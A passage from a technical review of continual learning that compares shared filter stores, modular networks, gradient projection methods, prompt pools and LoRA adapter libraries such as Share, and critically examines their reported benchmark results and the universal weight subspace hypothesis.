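Lee, Stokes and Eaton (2019), in *Learning Shared Knowledge for Deep Lifelong Learning Using Deconvolutional Networks*, point out that deep networks usually transfer knowledge by sharing their lower layers or by building on features from other tasks. Linear libraries such as ELLA are more flexible because they build all of each task's parameters from shared pieces. The paper's network applies this idea to filters, the small grids of weights that mostly make up image networks and respond to particular patterns wherever they occur in a picture.

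Each layer has a small store of numbers that all tasks share. To produce a task's filters, the network expands this store into filter-sized patterns by deconvolution, then takes weighted sums of the patterns. Each task has its own numbers for controlling both steps, and these act as its coefficients.

For example, suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 weights. It contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 grids of nine weights each, or 36,864 weights. If the store yields four patterns, each grid needs four coefficients, so a new task adds 16,384 numbers plus the few that control the expansion. This is less than half as many as a separate layer would add, but still far more than ELLA's handful of coefficients per task. The network also needs the task identity to select the right coefficients.

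Training keeps changing the store, so a new task can alter the filters of every earlier task. In experiments on two image collections, Lee, Stokes and Eaton found that the network resisted forgetting and that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones without retraining. But the design doesn't guarantee either result. A follow-up paper, *Sharing Less is More*, found that several kinds of network did much better when they shared only the appropriate layers. Its method alternates between estimating which layers to share and training the weights.

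Separating shared features from task-specific ones can also limit forgetting. In *Adversarial Continual Learning* (2020), Ebrahimi and colleagues use one shared module for all tasks and a small private module for each task, and the readout uses both. A second network learns to predict from the shared features which task an image came from, while the shared module is trained to make that prediction harder. This pushes task-specific information into the private modules. Replaying a few old examples protects the shared module, and each private module stays fixed after training on its task.

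Ebrahimi and colleagues report that shared features are much less prone to forgetting than private ones. Shared features may survive only because the network keeps learning them from later tasks, as Hess and colleagues found for other features that seemed to last.

### Composing modules in two stages

In a modular network, each task uses its own combination of reusable parts, called modules. Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, argue that a learner should first try to solve a new task with its existing modules unchanged, because early updates are mostly wrong and could ruin them.

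In their main design, each module is one layer, and any module can appear at any depth. With four modules, the output at one depth is

c1·m1(h) + c2·m2(h) + c3·m3(h) + c4·m4(h)

where h is the output of the depth below and the coefficients add up to 1. Four depths therefore need 16 coefficients per task. Each task also has its own readout and sometimes its own input layer, so the network needs the task identity. Training works as follows:

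1. Train the first four tasks jointly, in fixed random arrangements, so that the modules work in many positions.
2. For each new task, freeze the modules and train only the coefficients.
3. Occasionally freeze the coefficients and update the modules, using replay or elastic weight consolidation to protect old tasks.
4. Train with one extra module in alternate steps, and keep it only if it lowers the error on held-out data.

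The table shows average final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes. The columns differ in what happens to old modules during step 3.

| Training | Replay | Elastic weight consolidation | No protection | No updates to old modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with new modules | 77.6 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 78.4 |
| Two stages, fixed number of modules | 58.7 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
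| Modules and coefficients trained together | 65.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | – |

Adding modules mattered most here. Without new modules, training in two stages did worse than training everything together with replay. Never updating old modules gave the best result, so high accuracy did not require backward transfer. Updating them does save space, though, because the version with frozen modules had to add far more modules on simpler image tasks.

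A modular network helps most when tasks are diverse. Mendez and Eaton mixed 40 tasks involving digits, clothing and birds, using a pretrained network to supply the features for the birds. With replay, a single network shared by all tasks reached 47.4% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the modular one. On exam results from London schools, however, one linear model for all schools had a typical error of 10.34, lower than the library's 10.65. These schools are so similar that separate coefficients helped little.

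The modules can also have recognisable functions. In a small network that drew the digit 4, changing one module's coefficient made the strokes thicker or thinner on both tasks that Mendez and Eaton examined.

### Searching for the right modules

Trying every combination of modules soon becomes impossible. With 100 modules to choose from at each of seven layers, there are 100 trillion combinations. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) reduces the search to seven candidates per task.

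Veniat and colleagues first run the new task's images through every old task's network. In each network's feature space, they give each image the label of the most similar other image, and they pick the old task whose features give the best accuracy. They then build candidate networks for the new task, each of which keeps the chosen task's modules up to some layer and uses new modules above it. They train all the candidates, keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data, and add its new modules to the library. Old modules never change, so there is no forgetting and no backward transfer. When they picked the old task at random instead, the method stopped sharing modules altogether.

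They also wanted a test that measures transfer. On two popular benchmarks, scrambled digits and CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, their method shared no modules and trained a separate model for each task. The tasks were distinct and had plenty of data, so such benchmarks are poor tests of how well a method reuses what it has learned.

Their alternative, CTrL, consists of task sequences drawn from seven image collections. In four of the short sequences, the first task returns in a different form at the end, after unrelated tasks. It may have much less data, much more data, changed inputs (digits on a new background colour) or shuffled labels. In a fifth, all the tasks are unrelated. The last five columns of the table give forward transfer on the final task, in percentage points rounded to the nearest ten.

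| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Memory (MB) | Less data | More data | New inputs | New labels | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 58 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 43 | 7.3 | 30 | −30 | 30 | 30 | −40 |
| Shared network, own first layer per task | 41 | 2.5 | 30 | −30 | 40 | −10 | −40 |
| Progressive network | 57 | 48.2 | 30 | −20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
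| Module search | 64 | 11.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The module search transfers well when an old task returns with little data or with new labels, and it avoids negative transfer by adding new modules when no existing ones fit. It gains nothing when the inputs change, because it can't replace a lower module while keeping the ones above it. A network with a separate first layer for each task gains 40 points in that case, but does badly on most other sequences. Every method relies on an assumption about which part of a task will change. The progressive network used over three times the memory of separate models without being more accurate.

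On a sequence of 100 tasks, the module search was 18 points more accurate than separate models and used less than half their memory. It needs about five times as much computation on the short sequences, though the candidates can train in parallel. It also needs the task identity at test time. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) removes this requirement by having each module estimate its own relevance from the input.

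### Protecting a subspace

A network of fixed size can also protect old tasks by restricting the direction of each update. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients from old tasks and removes any part of a new gradient that points along them. But each stored gradient contains one number for every weight it protects, so memory use grows quickly, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes.

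Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, store directions in each layer's inputs instead. If a layer computes W·x from an input x, the gradient for W is

gradient = (error at the layer's output) × xᵀ

so each row of it is a multiple of x. Training on a task therefore changes the weights only along directions that the task's inputs use. If a later update ΔW has no component along an old input x, then ΔW·x = 0 and the layer gives the same output as before. If this holds in every layer, the old task's features don't change anywhere in the network.

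After each task, Saha and colleagues run a sample of its data through the network and find the few directions that account for nearly all of each layer's input, typically 95% or more. They add these to a table M, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. During later tasks, they replace each gradient g by

g − g·M·Mᵀ

which removes the part of g that lies along the stored directions.

For example, take a unit with two weights, W = (1, 1). For task A's input, a = (0.6, 0.8), it outputs 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, which is correct. For task B's input, b = (2, 1), it outputs 3, but the correct output is 2. The gradient of half the squared error on task B is g = (2, 1). Its component along a is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

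| | Weights | Answer on task A (target 1.4) | Answer on task B (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning B | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 3 |
| After ordinary training on B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 2 |
| After training with projection | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 | 2 |

Both kinds of training solve task B, but only projection preserves task A. Projection slows learning, however. It reduces the squared length of the gradient from 5 to 1, so a small step lowers task B's loss only a fifth as much.

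If task B's inputs lie entirely along a, the projection removes the whole gradient and the unit can't learn anything. This is right if any change would harm task A. But if the two tasks are identical and the weights are slightly wrong because task A had little data, task B's data could improve performance on both. The projection still blocks the update, because it depends only on which inputs task A used, not on whether the unit's answers were correct.

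On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, gradient projection memory reached an average accuracy of 72.5% with no measurable forgetting, compared with 68.8% for elastic weight consolidation and 79.6% for joint training. On scrambled digits, it was 11 points more accurate than orthogonal gradient descent and used about 1/400 of the memory. The method didn't need the task identity in that experiment because all tasks shared one readout, but it did in the other experiments, where each task had its own.

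The network eventually runs out of free directions. After five tasks from unrelated image collections, 78% of the directions were off limits. Lowering the 95% threshold frees some of them but allows more forgetting, so the threshold controls the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

### Reusing protected directions

A new task that resembles an old one needs the same directions and so loses most of its gradient, even though it should have the most to gain from transfer. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, solve this by letting the new task rescale the protected part of the weights without changing the stored values. For each layer, they measure how much of the new task's gradient lies in each old task's subspace, and select up to two old tasks with the largest share. The new task then uses

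effective weights = W − W·B·Bᵀ + W·B·Q·Bᵀ

for each selected task, where the columns of B are the old task's directions. The small table Q belongs to the new task. If Q is the identity matrix, the weights stay as they were, and other values stretch, shrink or mix the old task's contribution. Each Q therefore contains a new task's coefficients for a shared subspace.

Suppose a new task has the input −a and needs the answer 1.4. No single W can give 1.4 for both a and −a, and projection would prevent the network from learning the new task. In the example above, the initial weights (1, 1) split into (0.84, 1.12) along a and (0.16, −0.12) perpendicular to it. Setting Q = −1 reverses the part along a, so the new task uses (−0.84, −1.12) + (0.16, −0.12) = (−0.68, −1.24). This gives 1.4 for −a, while task A still uses (1, 1).

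TRGP raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5% on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and from 91.2% to 93.6% on the five image collections. It chooses related tasks separately for each layer, and using the same ones for all layers lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 73.3%. On scrambled digits, TRGP raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.3%, but it needs the task identity there to select Q and the original method doesn't, so part of this gain may come from the extra information.

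Later variants loosen the method further. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) gives the selected old tasks unequal weights, and *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) allows updates that are not fully orthogonal to the protected space.

### Choosing when to share: ETCL

*Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ETCL, a method that combines frozen weights, projection and a test of task similarity. ETCL gives each task a mask that selects between 20% and 50% of the weights in each layer. A new task can use weights that old tasks trained, but it can change only weights that no earlier task has used. A mask takes one bit per weight and a weight normally takes 32 bits, so the masks for 32 tasks need as much memory as another copy of the network.

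To find similar tasks, ETCL runs 5% of the new task's data through the current trained network and an untrained one with random weights. It extracts the main directions of the features in each network and measures their distance from the stored directions of every old task. An old task counts as similar if it is relatively closer in the trained network than in the untrained one, by at least a set threshold. The test assumes that this happens when training has produced features that suit both tasks.

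The published rule is hard to follow literally because its thresholds, which are between 0.5 and 0.95, seem too high. The rule divides each distance by the sum of the distances to all old tasks, so with ten roughly equidistant tasks each share is about 0.1, and the difference between two such shares could never reach 0.5. The code may scale the distances differently.

If ETCL finds similar tasks, it adds the gradient calculated with the most similar task's mask to the new task's gradient at the start of training. This steers the choice of weights towards those that were useful for the old task. During training, ETCL also pulls the readouts of similar tasks closer together and updates the old readouts, using gradient projection to limit the harm. All other old weights stay frozen, so backward transfer can occur only through the readouts.

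| Average final accuracy (%) | Separate models | Gradient projection memory | TRGP | ETCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissimilar tasks* | | | | |
| Scrambled digits, 10 tasks | 96.7 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 79.6 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of related classes | 61.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 69.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 74.2 |
| Five image collections | 93.6 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
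| *Similar tasks* | | | | |
| Handwriting, 10 writers | 69.9 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 80.3 |
| Handwriting, 35 writers | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| Smile detection, 10 celebrities | 75.6 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 87.3 |
| Smile detection, 20 celebrities | 76.1 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 86.8 |
| *Mixed tasks* | | | | |
| Handwriting, 20 tasks | 77.4 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 and smile detection, 20 tasks | 64.5 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 68.3 |

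On similar tasks, ETCL beats separate models by 10 to 12 points. Nearly all of this is forward transfer, which averages 10.6 points, while backward transfer averages 1.1. Removing the readout step lowers accuracy on the ten writers from 80.3% to 69.4%, far more than the 1.4 points of backward transfer there, so the step must mainly help new tasks. Detecting smiles is much the same task whichever celebrity is in the picture, so a single network trained jointly on all the pictures might do as well or better, but the study doesn't report one for these sequences.

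On dissimilar tasks, ETCL forgets nothing, but it falls slightly below separate models on two of the five sequences. Its lead on the others is uncertain. Three of the figures for separate models match, to two decimal places, those that Saha and colleagues reported for joint training. One of these is for MiniImageNet, on which Saha and colleagues trained for 10 passes through the data, while ETCL was trained for 200. If the figure comes from their study, ETCL's lead of almost five points may be due to longer training.

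### What each mechanism gives up

| Mechanism | What each new task adds | Can old tasks improve later? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive network | A column and links to all earlier ones | No | Compact size |
| Filters from a shared store | Coefficients for every layer | Yes | Guaranteed protection of old tasks |
| Modules with updates | Coefficients, sometimes a module, and data or weight records | Yes | Guaranteed protection of old tasks |
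| Module search with frozen modules | New modules where old ones don't fit | No | Backward transfer |
| Gradient projection memory | Stored directions, up to a fixed maximum | Hardly | Plasticity |
| TRGP | Stored directions and scaling tables | Hardly | Plasticity, but less for related tasks |
| ETCL | A mask and a readout | Only through readouts | Unused weights for future tasks |

Saha and colleagues' comparison on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks of related classes shows the trade-off between enlarging a network and losing plasticity. Training 20 separate models gave 61.0% accuracy at 20 times the size of one network. A progressive network, whose added columns must have been much smaller than the first, reached 50.8% at 2.7 times the size. Gradient projection memory reached 57.7% without enlarging the network, although that size excludes the directions it stores. It was about three points less accurate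 than separate models and saved nearly all of their memory, but a longer or more varied sequence of tasks would leave it less room to learn.

Giving up backward transfer has done much less harm. In Mendez and Eaton's CIFAR-100 experiment, freezing old modules worked slightly better than updating them, and ETCL gained about ten times as much from forward transfer as from backward transfer. Old tasks have more to gain when they started with little data, as in the CTrL sequence where the first task returns with much more data. But CTrL scores that sequence by accuracy on the returning task, which doesn't show whether the earlier version would also have improved.

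## Can a pretrained model serve as the shared library?

Most of the methods in the previous section build their features during the task sequence and then have to protect them. A pretrained model starts the first task with thousands of features learned from a broad collection of images or text. If those features suit the tasks, most of the network can stay fixed, and each task needs only a readout or a small set of added parameters. The questions are then how much each task has to add and whether tasks can share those additions too.

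### Pretraining and scale

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks were much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from random weights. This held for ResNets and for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Resistance grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Ramasesh and colleagues also conclude that diverse pretraining data can help limit forgetting.

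*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes a suggestion that features may become more orthogonal as models grow. That would reduce both interference and transfer between tasks, but a pretrained model depends less on such transfer because it already has many useful features. Pretrained models may also forget less because their weights lie in flatter regions of the loss, where changing them does less damage. The kind of pretraining may matter too. In one study covered by the summary, pretraining without labels reduced forgetting, while pretraining with labels hurt performance.

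The evidence on size alone is mixed. Graldi and colleagues cite one study in which larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained, and another in which longer training removed the benefit of size. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a benefit from size in robot-control models trained from random weights. The smallest version had a forgetting score of 0.110, while one with about 330 million parameters scored −0.048, meaning its performance on earlier tasks improved slightly. That comparison covered only four versions. For language models given further training, *RL's Razor* (2025) and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent benefit from size.

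### How far frozen features go

The simplest way to use a pretrained network is to keep its weights fixed. The learner stores the average features of each class and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, as Davari and colleagues did for old tasks. Learning a new class adds an average but doesn't change the old ones. Accuracy still falls as classes accumulate, because there are more classes to confuse each image with, but the final result doesn't depend on the order of the tasks.

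Training a readout by gradient descent is less safe, because the readout can forget earlier tasks even if the features never change. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Training the whole network on one task after another gave a final accuracy of 30.4%. Training only a linear readout on frozen features gave 68.4%, but accuracy on earlier tasks still dropped by about 22 points, since training on later classes could shift the readout away from earlier ones.

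A continual learning method built on a pretrained model should therefore do better than the unchanged model, or its extra training achieves nothing. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for its method, CoRe, which adjusts a network's features within a small subspace. The table shows final accuracy in the class-incremental setting. The first column, which the paper labels only "ViT" (vision transformer), appears to be the network with its pretrained features unchanged.

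| Final accuracy (%) | Pretrained network | Finetuning | Prompts | Adapters | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and so on) | 54.6 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that often fool classifiers) | 49.4 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 53.6 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
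| OmniBenchmark | 73.2 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| VTAB | 84.4 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Mean | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 72.2 |

On average, CoRe raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the unchanged network, while ordinary finetuning lowered it slightly. The gain depends heavily on the images. It was almost 10 points on drawings and sculptures, which look unlike most photographs, but only 0.2 on birds. In the task-incremental setting, CoRe raised accuracy from 66.2% to 74.9% on types of aircraft but only from 93.2% to 93.4% on scenes. On CORe50, a collection of objects filmed under changing backgrounds and lighting, the unchanged network was the most accurate, at 61.5% against CoRe's 59.9%.

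### Prompt pools

One way to adapt a frozen network is to change its input. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. A prompt is a short series of extra, trainable tokens. The network processes them together with the image's tokens, so they influence its features without changing its weights.

Learning to Prompt, or L2P (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key, which is another learned list of numbers. The method first runs the image through the frozen network without any prompts. It then selects the few prompts whose keys are most similar to the resulting features and runs the image through again with those prompts attached. Training adjusts the selected prompts and the readout, and moves the selected keys closer to the image's features. The pool is a library, and because L2P selects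 from it based on the input, it doesn't need the task identity. But L2P may select the same prompts for two tasks with similar images, and training on the later task can then overwrite what those prompts stored from the earlier one.

DualPrompt, from the same group in 2022, separates general knowledge from task-specific knowledge. All tasks train one shared prompt, and each task also has a prompt of its own, attached at different layers. At test time, the image's features determine which task's prompt to use. CODA-Prompt (Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2023) replaces the choice with a weighted sum:

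prompt = c1·P1 + c2·P2 + … + cM·PM

Each P is a learned component, and its coefficient measures how well the image's features match that component's key. The components form a shared basis, with coefficients that vary from image to image. Each new task adds components and freezes the old ones.

Kaushik and colleagues list CIFAR-100 accuracies of 83.1% for L2P, 84.8% for DualPrompt and 86.3% for CODA-Prompt. Luo and colleagues report 81.3% for the unchanged network. They split the classes into 20 tasks instead of ten, but this makes no difference if the network classifies by class averages. In that case, the three prompt pools would add about 2 to 5 points, although comparisons across studies are rough.

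*Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (Bai, Shang and colleagues, 2024) treats pretrained features as the shared basis. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pretraining gives each token features that reflect its meaning. The method represents a text as a weighted average of its tokens' features, and the model learns how to set the weights for each task. To recognise a positive film review, for example, it could give most weight to "charisma" and "happy". The similarity between two tasks' texts then depends on what the words mean, even if the model hasn't trained on one of the tasks yet.

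If a boy is crying in one sentence and happy about the view in the other, the features of "crying" and "happy" may not be clearly opposed. A second version of the model therefore also uses neighbouring words that are not in the text, such as "sad". Bai and colleagues report that their models greatly reduce forgetting without replay. Their method also trains each new readout before the rest of the model, which helped in the 2020 experiments on image networks too.

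### LoRA adapters that avoid or share directions

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small correction to a frozen table of weights, W0:

output = W0·x + B·A·x

If W0 is an n by d matrix, then A is r by d and B is n by r. Training changes only A and B. A picks out r directions in the input, where the rank r is small, and B determines what each direction adds to the output. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

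Giving each task its own adapter prevents forgetting, but the tasks then share only the pretrained model, and choosing an adapter requires knowing the task. O-LoRA (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by adding all the adapters together. To limit interference, it freezes old adapters and penalises overlap between the rows of the new adapter's matrix A and those of the old ones. The old rows approximate the directions that matter to old tasks.

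InfLoRA (Liang and Li, 2024) estimates those directions from the inputs, much as gradient projection memory does. Before training on a task, it fixes the rows of A perpendicular to the main directions of old inputs. Training then adjusts only B, so the model's answers on old tasks hardly change.

Bai and colleagues object that orthogonal subspaces also limit transfer, because they make the inner product of two tasks' gradients zero.

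SD-LoRA (Wu, Piao and colleagues, 2025) lets a new task reuse old directions. It separates each adapter's direction from its size:

weights = W0 + c1·D1 + c2·D2 + … + ct·Dt

Each D is one task's B·A, scaled to a length of 1. When task t arrives, training freezes the old D's but adjusts all the c's along with the new D. If the new task resembles task 1, training can increase c1 instead of learning the same correction again. The final model uses the same c's for every task, so it doesn't need to be told which task an input comes from. But changing c1 for the new task also changes the answers on task 1, so freezing the old D's doesn't rule out forgetting.

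Adapters for different tasks may overlap very little even without a penalty. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, trained 168 adapters for eight image tasks on seven pretrained models. They compared adapters by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On the same model, adapters from separate training runs on one task had an average similarity of 0.424, while adapters for different tasks averaged 0.014. Kawamoto and colleagues caution that perpendicular weight changes can still affect the same predictions.

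### How Share builds a library from adapters

Kaushik and colleagues' method, Share, gives all tasks one set of directions and each task its own coefficients. For an adapted table of weights,

output = W0·x + (β·eβ)·(α·eα)ᵀ·x

The k columns of β are shared output directions, and the k columns of α are shared input directions. The tables eβ and eα contain a task's coefficients, with k rows and p columns each. Together they replace the B and A of an ordinary adapter. The method works as follows:

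1. Place the B tables of all available adapters side by side, subtract their mean and find the k leading directions by singular value decomposition. This procedure finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the tables' total squared size each one captures. Do the same for the A tables. A single adapter is enough to start with.
2. For a new task, copy a few of the leading directions as temporary ones, give them random coefficients, and train both on the task's data. If someone supplies a finished adapter instead, skip this step.
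3. Rebuild each old task's adapter from the library and its coefficients, add the new adapter, and find the k leading directions again.
4. Compute every task's coefficients for the new directions by projection and delete the temporary directions.
5. If the new task's data are available, train its coefficients a little more.

None of these steps needs data from old tasks. The library stays the same size, and each task adds only its coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues call this "almost" strict continual learning because the strict version allows no growth.

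The experiment with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, used k = 32 and p = 8. Each adapted table therefore needed 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 coefficients per task, compared with 49,152 parameters for an ordinary adapter of rank 32. For the whole model, this came to about 12,000 numbers instead of 1.2 million. The saving is much smaller during step 2, when the number of trainable parameters temporarily rises to 450,000.

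In the one-column example for ELLA, the two tasks had parameters (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, Share would merge these into the direction halfway between them, (0.949, 0.316), and give both tasks a coefficient of 0.949. Each task then has a squared error of 0.1, and the total of 0.2 is the lowest that one direction allows. But Share now stores task 1 as (0.9, 0.3) and no longer has the original (1, 0). The next merge starts from this copy, so even a larger library couldn't recover the original parameters.

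Unlike ELLA, Share ranks directions only by their size in the adapters, not by how much they matter to each task. It can therefore discard a small change in the weights that has a large effect on the model's answers on a task.

### When the library lacks a direction

Kaushik and colleagues prove that the squared error of a merge equals the sum of the squared singular values of the directions it discards. Keeping any other k directions would not reduce this error. The result covers a single merge and applies to error in the weights, so it doesn't bound the loss of accuracy.

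A second bound applies when training on a new task fits only coefficients for a fixed library. The error then has two parts. One shrinks with more training examples and grows with k, and the other comes from whatever part of the correct adapter the library cannot represent. A separate adapter avoids the second part, but its error from limited data depends on its own rank instead of k. This tradeoff resembles the condition for sharing in linear models.

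Share's bound is therefore of little use when the correct adapter lies largely outside the library. More data can't reduce that part of the error, and a separate adapter can do much better. Temporary directions can supply the missing part, but the merge that follows keeps only k directions overall, so an unusual task may lose its directions again if many other tasks rely on different ones. The bound also can't predict when this will happen in practice, because it has unspecified constants and assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

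### How well Share works

Kaushik and colleagues tested Share with RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. In CoLA, for example, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MRPC it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The scores for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies.

| | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | STS-B | QNLI | SST-2 | Average |
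|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA adapters | 59.56 | 86.76 | 77.61 | 90.81 | 92.53 | 93.35 | 83.43 |
| Share, just after learning each task | 56.00 | 68.38 | 73.29 | 88.91 | 91.84 | 93.58 | – |
| Share, after all six tasks | 55.99 | 68.38 | 73.29 | 88.91 | 91.95 | 93.58 | 78.69 |
| Share-full | 59.81 | 86.99 | 77.62 | 90.80 | 92.66 | 93.39 | 83.44 |

Share forgot almost nothing, but it finished 4.74 points below separate adapters. Almost two thirds of that gap comes from MRPC, where Share scored 68.38 at every stage. The standard MRPC validation set has 408 sentence pairs, 279 of which have the same meaning, so a model that always answers "same" scores 279/408 = 68.38%. Share probably learned nothing useful about this task and so had nothing to forget.

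Share-full matches separate adapters, but it isn't strictly continual because it may use data from earlier tasks to retrain those tasks' coefficients. Its six scores average 83.55, although the published average is 83.44. The scores show that the library can represent all six tasks, including MRPC, and that the strictly continual version's main problem is finding the right coefficients.

Kaushik and colleagues present a rise on CoLA from 56.00 to 59.81 as evidence of backward transfer, but the first score comes from the strict version and the second from Share-full. Within the strict version, the score rose to 56.50 after two more tasks and then fell to 55.99. The other changes on earlier tasks were also under half a point.

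The claimed 281-fold saving in memory also needs qualifying. It compares 0.29 MB for Share with 81.6 MB for six adapters. At four bytes per number, the coefficients for six tasks already take up 0.29 MB, so the figure seems to leave out the shared directions. Including them would add about 4.7 MB and reduce the saving to about sixteenfold. With hundreds of tasks, the directions matter much less because all the tasks share them.

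The image results are stronger. On CIFAR-100, Share reached 94.20% accuracy, the same as joint training, with a forgetting score of 0.40. An earlier prompt-based method, DAP, scored 94.05% and 0.41, so the difference is well within the margin of error. Share needs each image's task identity to select the right coefficients, and the paper doesn't explain where that information comes from. If Share received the task identity and the prompt methods did not, Share had an advantage in the comparison. When estimating the orientation of objects in photographs, Share got 81.8% right, compared with 79.3% for the best of three methods that replay old data and 88.1% for joint training.

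The most demanding test used 500 public adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Share processed them 50 at a time and kept 32 directions throughout. Scores measure how closely the model's text matches a reference answer. On nine tasks outside the library's distribution, Share averaged 55.89 and the tasks' own adapters averaged 73.75. Share kept 95% of the adapter's score on one task but 53% on another. TIES, which merges all the adapters into one, averaged 21.12.

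Share also lost accuracy on tasks whose adapters it had merged into the library. Across 22 of these tasks, its final average was 67.47, compared with 81.52 for the original adapters. Most of this loss occurred as soon as the adapters joined, when the average fell to 69.4. Later merges removed only about two more points. On one task, the score fell from 95.45 to 45.13 when the adapter joined and then hardly changed. Kaushik and colleagues report that most tasks kept 90–99% of their performance, but they measure this against Share's first score, which leaves out the initial loss. The library was stable but too small, or too poorly matched, for many of the tasks.

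### Do all networks share one subspace?

Share assumes that adapters for one pretrained model have a low-dimensional subspace in common. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader proposal that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights, data or task. If so, a library could be ready before any model is trained for a new task, and learning the task would only require finding its coefficients.

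The evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including 500 Mistral-7B adapters and about 500 vision transformers. For each layer, the researchers stacked the weights from different models, subtracted the mean and looked for the directions along which the weights varied most. For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the variation. Adapters rebuilt from those directions performed well, but adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did not.

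They then projected five vision transformers that were not used to build the library onto 16 shared directions. Average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. In another test, they trained about 10,000 coefficients to learn new image tasks, instead of 86 million weights. Training the coefficients gave 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for training the weights. On types of flowers, the figures were 90.1% and 98.8%. A shared subspace can therefore be useful, but it leaves out more for some tasks than for others.

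It is less clear that the subspace is universal. An anonymous Hacker News commenter, augment_me (2025), objected that the transformer evidence relies on models finetuned from a shared starting point. Such models would resemble each other even if training had no tendency to converge. The source is weak, but the objection is reasonable and applies to all 500 Mistral adapters, because they modify the same pretrained model.

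The test with nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch avoids this problem. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt networks using patterns found in the others, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But they looked for common patterns in individual kernels, the small grids of weights that scan an image. A 3-by-3 kernel has only nine numbers, and about half of the weights in a ResNet-50 are in 1-by-1 kernels, which are single numbers and have no pattern. The networks may therefore have similar kernels but combine them in completely different ways.

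The mathematical part of the paper shows when a shared subspace can be estimated from enough well-trained models. It doesn't show that one exists, and Kaushik and colleagues say that it doesn't prove universality. They also note that different pairs of B and A can produce the same adapter, so patterns found in B or A alone may partly reflect how training happened to split the adapter between them. *Position*, a May 2026 paper, calls the evidence for universal subspaces "still preliminary".

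None of the other studies from 2026 repeats the original analysis, but several are relevant to it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compared small networks that had learned the same task from different random weights. Their main weight subspaces had an overlap score of 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. The networks had learned equivalent representations but arranged them differently. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) found that networks with different starting weights developed a shared subspace in their first layer under some training conditions, while under others their overlap was no greater than chance.

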